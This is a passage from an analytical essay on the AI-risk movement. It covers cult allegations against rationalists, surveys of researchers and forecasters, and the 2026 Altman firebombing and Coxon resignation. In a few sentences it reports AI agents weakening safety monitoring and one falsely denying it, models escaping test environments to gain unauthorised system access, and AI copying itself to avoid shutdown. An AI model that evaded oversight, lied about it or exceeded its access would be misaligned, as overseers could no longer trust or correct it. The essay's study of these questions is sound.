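| Dependence on a leader | Alleged by the authorities, but not tested in court | Considerable: Anders set the aims, and senior staff worked on juniors' minds | Weak: Yudkowsky has influence but controls few homes or jobs |
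| Punishment of dissent | Little public evidence | Pressure to keep quiet, and fear of rival factions | Usually none, with exceptions such as the basilisk ban |

The wider community doesn't meet most of these criteria. Most of its members live far from Berkeley, take part online and can easily leave. Christiano and Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky in public for years without losing their standing, and most people who read him think AI is much less likely to kill everyone than he does. The Zizians also don't represent the community, since they blockaded its reunion and one of its members set up a website in 2023 to warn others about them.

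But the community prides itself on hearing out strange people, and this has sometimes made it slow to deal with dangerous ones. In 2018 several women accused the leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, of abuse. CFAR had worked with him despite earlier complaints, and it later published an account of its mistakes.

### The missing base rate

It is hard to judge whether half a dozen such groups is a lot, because nobody knows how many to expect. The psychologist Margaret Singer estimated in 1995 that the United States had 3,000 to 5,000 cults. The higher figure is about 1.9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, if 10,000 people have been active rationalists, you would expect about 0.19 cults among them, and six would be about thirty times that number.

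That comparison is unfair to the rationalists. Singer's figure, which is little better than a guess, covers cults that existed at one time, while Brennan's half dozen appeared over about fifteen years. If a typical group lasts five years, the expected number triples. Cults also recruit mostly young adults, who make up about a quarter of Americans but most of this community, so the number might then quadruple, to a little over two. Rationalists also write extensively about their own community, while a prayer group or yoga studio that became a cult might never be noticed. On these rough assumptions, the community still has more such groups than expected, but the excess is small enough that a different definition of "cult" could remove it.

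The numbers are even less informative for groups linked to killings, because there has been only one. If such groups arise at random, seeing one is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 (95% confidence interval). The Zizians might be a freak event, or the community might have been lucky to produce only one such group.

Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would use the same definition to count splinter groups among the rationalists and in other communities that offer bright young people a demanding cause, such as campus ministries, radical political groups and meditation centres.

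## Do people outside the subculture share the fear? Surveys, forecasters and the question of origins

Even if the rationalists have produced more than their share of cults, that is very weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Many critics nonetheless dismiss the movement's warning because of its history. They argue that the fear grew up among people who freeze their dead and suspect that the world is a simulation, so it is probably another of their fantasies. The usual reply is that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists don't hold the daydream against the theory, because they accept the ring on the basis of experiments.

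The reply works for anyone who can check the argument. Most people can't, so they have to rely on the opinions of those who seem to know. For them, it matters a great deal how the people they rely on came to be worried.

### When origins matter

A belief's origin is a good reason to doubt it if the process that spread it would have done so whether or not it was true. If a newspaper prints every rumour of an escaped tiger because tigers sell papers, its reports are almost no evidence that a tiger has escaped. Some of the processes described in earlier sections could work like this. A forum attracts people who already find AI frightening, and a foundation that considers AI dangerous pays others to study the danger. Sceptics can have the same problem, since someone whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to think it safe. Discovering such a process removes a reason to believe the claim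 but doesn't show that the claim is false.

The origins of the fear also matter because experts who repeat one source provide less evidence than experts who reach the same conclusion independently. Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 99 that AI will cause a catastrophe, a 1% probability, and that an expert is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hearing one alarmed expert then doubles your odds, to 2 to 99. If ten experts reach the same conclusion independently, you double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. If all ten are repeating the same book, you have only one piece of evidence, and the probability is about 2%. If they drew on four separate sources, you double the odds four times, to 16 to 99, or about 14%.

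Real experts are rarely so easy to sort. Someone who learned the argument from Bostrom and then looked hard for a mistake in it is doing more than repeating him. Unworried experts count too, and if each halves the odds, ten of them cancel out ten alarmed ones and bring you back to 1%. So to weigh the fears of distinguished people, you also need to know how common the fear is among people who understand AI, and where they got it.

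### Surveys of AI researchers

Bostrom helped run one of the early surveys, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has since put similar questions to many more people. For the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and didn't mention risk in the invitation. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

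Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. Apparently the mention of losing control made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same. The 5% is therefore better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk than of how large it is. The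 figure has at least been stable, since *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the 2016 median for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5%.

Most of these researchers are not doomers. About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and more than half thought other people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. They also doubted the third of the four steps. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. Yet between 41% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

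The survey isn't independent of the movement. Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn and MacAskill, and name Yoshua Bengio among the participants. The title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up a common reaction. Grace answers such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or hardly at all, the median was still 5%.

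This is the most useful survey result on the question of origins, because people who can barely remember discussing the subject can't have learned to fear AI from years on LessWrong. But it also makes the number less impressive, because their answers weren't considered judgements. Some had probably picked up the idea from the news, which was full of it in 2023. The result shows that concern has spread far beyond the subculture, but not that thousands of experts separately worked through the argument and found it sound.

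A survey of people who select themselves out of interest in the subject gives very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of the first question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that only 3% put existential risks first among their concerns. One of the team, Karanam, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". These findings need not contradict those of AI Impacts, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that false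 information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts also points out that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, so their sample may be less representative despite its size.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines what separates the two sides. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees future AI as an agent that will develop its own drives. Only 21% knew the term for the third step, "instrumental convergence", at least fairly well, and the people least familiar with such terms were the least worried.

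Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. He may be right, but the correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. He also gave each participant a short text to read, such as one by Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, but none of the texts clearly changed anyone's opinion. If ignorance were the main obstacle, you would expect Russell's to have had more effect. The results are also relevant to the question of origins, because few respondents knew the doomers' vocabulary, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a mild statement, though, and 42% of the same respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

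Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

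The public is also worried. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll followed warnings from people in the industry, so it mostly measures how many people had heard those warnings and found them believable, and adds little to the warnings themselves.

### What the forecasters expected

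AI researchers are experts on AI, but not on predicting the future. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for good arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that barely narrowed over months of discussion.

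Nobody can score those answers until 2100, but 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved by the middle of 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so that July. The superforecasters, who were less worried about AI than the experts, had therefore also underestimated its progress more. This doesn't refute their 0.38% estimate, because they may have been wrong about mathematics contests and right about extinction, but it is a reason not to treat their figure as a neutral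 correction to the experts'.

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller experiment with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The most informative question they found was whether independent testers would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, answering it would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

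Koçak and colleagues point out that the dispute was not mainly about values, and neither were the disagreements in the podcast interviews they analysed. It was partly about timing, because many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but not soon. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried participant 40%.

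Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Panelists rated again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups' median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

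People can expect AI to matter more without expecting disaster. In that survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

The best-known converts were leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

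Hinton had met the argument long before he accepted it. *The New Yorker* described him talking with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015, when he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He says he changed his mind in early 2023, while working at Google on making computers more like brains so they would use less power. He had assumed this would also make them cleverer, but he came to think ordinary digital computers might already have the better way to learn. Thousands of copies of one network can each train on different data and then combine what they have learned, while people share knowledge much more slowly, through language. He was also struck that chatbots held far more knowledge than any person, even though their networks had far fewer connections than a brain. He left Google that May so he could speak freely.

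None of this came from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but Hinton's view of the danger is closer to theirs, since he too expects an AI to seek control. His estimate of the risk also shows how hard it is to separate one person's opinion from another's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as about 50%. Hinton has said that his own estimate is higher, but that he usually gives 10% to 20% to allow for people he respects who are less worried. Averaging that public figure with theirs counts their views twice, because it already allows for them.

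Bengio describes a similar shock from ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and began to think it might take only a few years. He had got part of the argument from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), but the danger did not feel urgent to him until he saw what ChatGPT could do. He says that thinking about his children and his young grandson made the danger harder to ignore.

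Russell has the closest ties to the movement. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, covered the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, and the third, in 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI. He praised *Superintelligence* on its publication, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start his research centre at Berkeley. But he presents the problem as a flaw in his own field. AI researchers had long defined a good machine as one that achieves whatever objective people give it. Russell argues that because people can't state their objectives completely, such a machine becomes more dangerous as it gets better at achieving them. He quotes Wiener, who made this point before Yudkowsky and Bostrom were born.

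The three count as fewer than three independent experts, let alone ten. If Bengio's debt to Russell reduces them to two separate sources, the rule used above would raise a probability of 1% to about 4%, instead of 7% for three. Joint statements also add less evidence than their long lists of signatures suggest. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading AI pioneers backed the warning in September 2026. They had already been giving much the same warning for three years.

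Still, Hinton and Bengio don't fit the critics' picture of a belief confined to one subculture. Both knew the argument for years without being persuaded by it. They changed their minds when AI systems improved, which is a reasonable response to new evidence.

### Researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and knows the technology as well as they do, thinks the risk is close to zero. His years as Meta's chief AI scientist gave him a commercial interest, but he has long held this view in public. He argues that today's language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, and that the desire to dominate others comes from human evolution, not from intelligence.

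Koçak and colleagues also extracted LeCun's reasoning from one of his long interviews. He argues that if an AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block it, much as a spam filter blocks spam. He also says that every new weapon in history has led to countermeasures, and that nobody will stay far enough ahead to take over because breakthroughs in AI spread quickly between companies. The last point has held up well so far, since the leading companies are often only months apart. But the assistant protects you only if it acts in your interest, and people disagree about whether anyone can ensure that.

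Koçak and colleagues discuss him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a serious bug. This is a strong argument against any guarantee of safety, but a weaker one for near-certain doom unless you also accept that the first serious bug would be fatal.

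Other sceptics have argued that the worry is premature. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many such objections but sorts them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it isn't a neutral catalogue. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said people were confusing progress on narrow problems with the enormous task of building a mind with a will of its own. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, thought designing safeguards for AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

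These objections were sensible in 2015. Russell answered Ng that the world was already spending huge sums on the trip to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there. Littman's objection is much weaker now, because researchers can study how capable agents misbehave instead of having to imagine such agents. LeCun's argument depends less on timing, since he could be right about countermeasures however soon powerful AI arrives.

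### The early predictions in December 2026

The transhumanists who first took superintelligence seriously made many predictions, and some of those that sounded most absurd in the 1990s have partly come true.

| Prediction | Who made it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will surpass people at the hardest intellectual work | Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and others | Partly true. AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics |
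| AI will help to design better AI | Good, then Yudkowsky | Partly true. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision |
| AI systems will act against their makers' wishes | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | True on a small scale. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving |
| Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge, 1993 | Not yet, if it means better than people at everything |
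| Uploaded minds may well come before AI built from scratch | Hanson, 2008 | False |
| Nanotechnology will probably become a deadly weapon by about 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | False |
| Science will revive the frozen and defeat ageing | Many Extropians | No sign of either |

They were right about computers and mostly wrong about bodies and molecules. They were also wrong about how AI would be built. Yudkowsky expected a small team to write a seed AI by hand, but companies train enormous networks on human writing. Most of the successful predictions were so vague that it is hard to say exactly when they came true.

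But the enthusiasts predicted the pace of progress better than most professionals. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Yudkowsky also did better than Christiano on the Olympiad. In early 2022 he put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at 8%. Since Yudkowsky considered the result twice as likely, it should double your odds that he has the better idea of how fast AI improves.

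It shouldn't do the same for his view that AI will kill everyone. Kurzweil and Moravec expected equally spectacular machines and looked forward to them. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally likely whether superintelligence turns out well or kills us, the proof isn't evidence for either outcome.

Success on capability does support the first of the four steps, so it matters to anyone who doubted that step. Someone who saw a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 10% chance that it would be fatal if it came, would have a p(doom) of 5%. If recent progress persuaded them that superintelligence was 90% likely, their p(doom) would rise to 9%. To get anywhere near Yudkowsky's figure, they would have to raise the 10% estimate too, and proofs in mathematics give them no reason to do that.

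Sceptics who relied on the lack of progress now have a weaker case. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that sixty years after Good's essay nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and that human researchers had thought of every important new design. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. The test was a poor choice because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. AI now does a good part of AI research, which weakens his main claim but doesn't refute it. People still supervise that work, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress.

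The misbehaving agents are more relevant to the danger than the proofs are. In two of OpenAI's cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have predicted something like this, but so would Christiano, who expected weaker systems to give researchers practice with such problems. The test between the two views is whether the fixes keep working on stronger systems. By September 2026, Christiano had become less comfortable about waiting to find out. Chivers quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

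## The public fights of 2026: an attack, a resignation and the charge of an apocalypse cult

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, called belief in AI risk a cult in June 2023, almost three years before anyone firebombed an AI executive's home. His essay "Why AI Will Save the World" compared the AI debate to Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted a ban on alcohol and bootleggers made money from it. He described the Baptists of AI as true believers whose fear has turned into a cult, and the bootleggers as chief executives who want licensing rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

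Peter Thiel took the religious comparison further in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and recordings reached the press. He suggested that the Antichrist of our time would be a Luddite who wants to stop science, and named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type. He argued that people who are frightened enough of extinction will accept a world government that promises them peace and safety. Thiel was once one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's institute.

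Until 2026, such remarks were mostly made in quarrels among people who knew one another. An attack in April and a resignation in September brought them to a much larger audience.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses owned by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set the top of a driveway gate on fire. At about 5 a.m. a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there. Nobody was hurt.

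*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, identifies Moreno-Gama from video at both places and describes a three-part document he was carrying. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also wrote that if he was going to advocate that others kill, he "must lead by example", and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if Altman survived, Moreno-Gama would take it as "a sign from the divine" for Altman to redeem himself.

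The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 and covers incendiary devices. The federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The state case is more serious. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, while Religion News Service counts 13 felonies. Prosecutors say the suspect planned for weeks and travelled with a gun, ammunition and a knife.

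Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he was in acute psychosis at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He had attended community college and worked at a pizzeria, and had no criminal record. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but refused bail to protect the public. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be an accomplice. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He has a diagnosis that could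 qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but as of July his lawyers weren't asking for it.

The headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer", and he does have ties to the movement's ideas. In a podcast interview in January, he described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. He also mused about violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI Discord server. Ward told reporters that the accused man had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger, according to The Washington Times (2026), and both accounts may be true.

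His illness doesn't rule out his beliefs as a cause. The warnings about AI could have led him to choose his target, and psychosis could have made him willing to attack. He started seeing a psychiatrist in February, a month after the podcast, but he may have been unwell for some time before that, so the dates don't show whether his illness began before or after the podcast.

### Andreessen's accusation

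On the day of the attack, Andreessen posted that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, with a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, saying that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed the accelerationists. Religion News Service reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the violence.

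The legal half of Andreessen's claim is wrong under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Manson sent his followers out to kill people, whereas Yudkowsky wrote books and articles and asked for a treaty.

The moral half is harder to dismiss, because a person who tells millions of readers that a few companies are about to kill their children can foresee that somebody may respond with violence. He therefore has a duty to argue against violence, clearly and often. But he has no duty to keep quiet if he thinks the warning is true, because then nobody could warn the public about anything serious. Andreessen should be wary of requiring silence himself, since an unstable reader could take his remark that delay is a form of murder as a reason to attack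 a regulator.

### Does a predicted catastrophe justify violence?

The worry behind Andreessen's post is reasonable, and it can be explained in the movement's own terms. Someone might believe that killing one executive would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save an expected 8,000 lives. The murder would look justified to anyone who accepted the estimate and counted only lives.

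The estimate is the weakest part. OpenAI would appoint another chief executive within days, and its competitors would carry on. The killing would also make everyone who shares the murderer's fear look dangerous, at a time when they are asking legislators to trust them. If this did even slightly more harm than the death did good, the expected saving would become an expected loss. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that among campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow governments or gain territory, 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stopping a technology is a different aim, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the view that violence is the more effective option.

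Yudkowsky's proposals also depend on governments, because a ban on superintelligence works only if it applies to every company in every country, and no individual can enforce that. Critics reply that he is hardly a pacifist, since he has called for air strikes on data centres that break such a ban. That is true, but enforcing a law that people know about in advance and can obey is different from an attack by a stranger with a bottle of petrol who has decided on his own who deserves to die. People draw the same distinction when they accept that the police may use force and vigilantes may not.

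In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", a 2008 post in the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that people are very good at convincing themselves that a terrible act would be for the common good, because our ancestors gained from such self-deception. Someone who thinks they have proved that they ought to kill is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a rare exception. He concluded that people should follow the rule against killing even when their own reasoning favors breaking it. If Ward's account of her client's psychosis is right, the client's case is a sad example of why the rule is needed.

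None of this will stop everyone. A person who is certain that the world is about to end may feel he has nothing to lose by trying something hopeless, so people who think doom is very likely have good reason to be careful how they say so. But the same is true of people who believe that abortion is mass murder or that oil companies are destroying the planet, and a few of them have turned to violence too. The Altman attack is a better test of Andreessen's charge than the Zizians are, since the Zizians aren't accused of attacking anyone over AI. But it is a single case, and the defendant may have been psychotic.

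### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

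According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and he left the industry altogether.

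The timing helped Coxon. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within a day. By 13 September they had 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had received, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). X counts a new view each time the same person sees a post, so these figures don't show how many people saw them.

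Surprisingly, senior figures at his employer, Anthropic, largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct, in the post that gave his estimate of more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he also published a plan to keep building AI.

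Amodei and Coxon seem to differ mainly over what to do. Amodei still thinks a careful company should stay in the race, and Coxon, who had worked at his company, did not. Paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the facts. That goes a little too far, because Amodei has long denied that anyone can show disaster to be probable, and "much more than I disagree" allows for that difference.

More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op, a covert campaign to manipulate the public. Musk once funded AI safety research and now runs a competitor of Anthropic, so he may have changed his mind about such warnings or objected to the source of this one. Within two days, the Washington Post reported that Coxon had become a target for the right.

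*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic were due to vest, so a deliberate stunt would have been expensive for him. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and few companies would choose that moment to have a senior scientist announce that they have no plan for keeping their future product from killing everyone. This is good evidence that both men meant what they said, but not that they were right.

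### An answer about somebody else

Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, published eight days after the resignation, that to judge the warning "we need to understand the people who are making it". Duncan introduces Coxon, then turns almost at once to the rationalists, describing the 2025 Secular Solstice in Berkeley, the Harry Potter novel, psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, a programme for breeding cleverer children, and the six deaths linked to the Zizians.

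There seems to be no evidence that Coxon belonged to this world. The Associated Press describes him only by his jobs, and Duncan's introduction mentions no connection to LessWrong, effective altruism or transhumanism. He must have come across the ideas at work, given Anthropic's early ties to effective altruism, but so have thousands of others in the industry, and he trained models rather than studying how to make them safe. If he picked up his fear from colleagues, he is not a fully independent witness, but he could still see for himself how quickly the models were improving and how the companies behaved.

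Duncan has a better case when he writes about institutions. Former members of the subculture work at AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that pay for research, so the public has good reason to ask who oversees them. The essay is less useful as an answer to Coxon. His main complaint was that companies are making a decision that belongs to everyone, and a reader could accept everything Duncan says about Berkeley and still agree with that complaint.

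### Critics on the left and right

Critics on the left have usually made one of two complaints. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is doing now, such as discrimination, surveillance and badly paid work. Timnit Gebru and other researchers made this argument against the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The second is that the warnings are advertising, because they make the product seem very powerful. Andreessen, Thiel and Musk make other charges, and the table shows how much these conflict with one another.

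| Charge | Made by | Do the people giving the warning believe it? | Who benefits from the fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Gebru, Torres | Often, yes | AI companies, which escape scrutiny |
| Industry hype | Ball and others | They needn't | AI companies, whose products look powerful |
| Cult | Andreessen | Yes, except for some executives | Large AI companies that want protection from rivals |
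| Route to state control | Thiel | Many do | Governments |
| Psy-op | Musk | No | Musk's charge doesn't settle this |

The accusations conflict most clearly over sincerity. Members of a cult believe its claims, while the people behind a psy-op or a marketing campaign don't believe their own. Andreessen avoids the problem by describing both "Baptists", who are sincere, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit, and he may be right that an industry can contain both. But Coxon doesn't fit either group very well. He gave up money, so he wasn't a bootlegger, and calling him a cultist requires some evidence of a cult.

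The critics also disagree about whom the fear helps. Critics on the left say it helps the AI companies, while Thiel sees it as a threat to all technology. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would fit both views to some extent, which is why Andreessen's complaint about licensing resembles a left-wing critique of monopoly. A ban like the one Sanders proposes would not fit both, since it would stop the largest companies first.

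There is some direct evidence on distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more anyway. The complaint is most plausible for legislators with limited time and foundations with limited budgets, who might neglect a present harm for a future one. The experiments didn't test this, since they measured only what readers thought after a few headlines.

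Thiel's objection also deserves more serious attention than it gets when he frames it in terms of the Antichrist. Governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence only by keeping track of powerful computers everywhere. At present that might look like nuclear inspection, because training a leading model takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. As training becomes more efficient, smaller computers will be enough, and inspectors would have to look in more and more places. Bostrom himself wrote in 2019 that some future technologies might be so dangerous that only near-total surveillance could contain them. People who want a ban should tell the public where the inspections would end. But the drawbacks of a ban aren't evidence against the danger, and Thiel's objection doesn't address any of the four steps.

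The dispute also does not divide neatly between left and right. Sanders has held a public conversation with Yudkowsky and agrees with Coxon. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

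### Paid creators and worried employees

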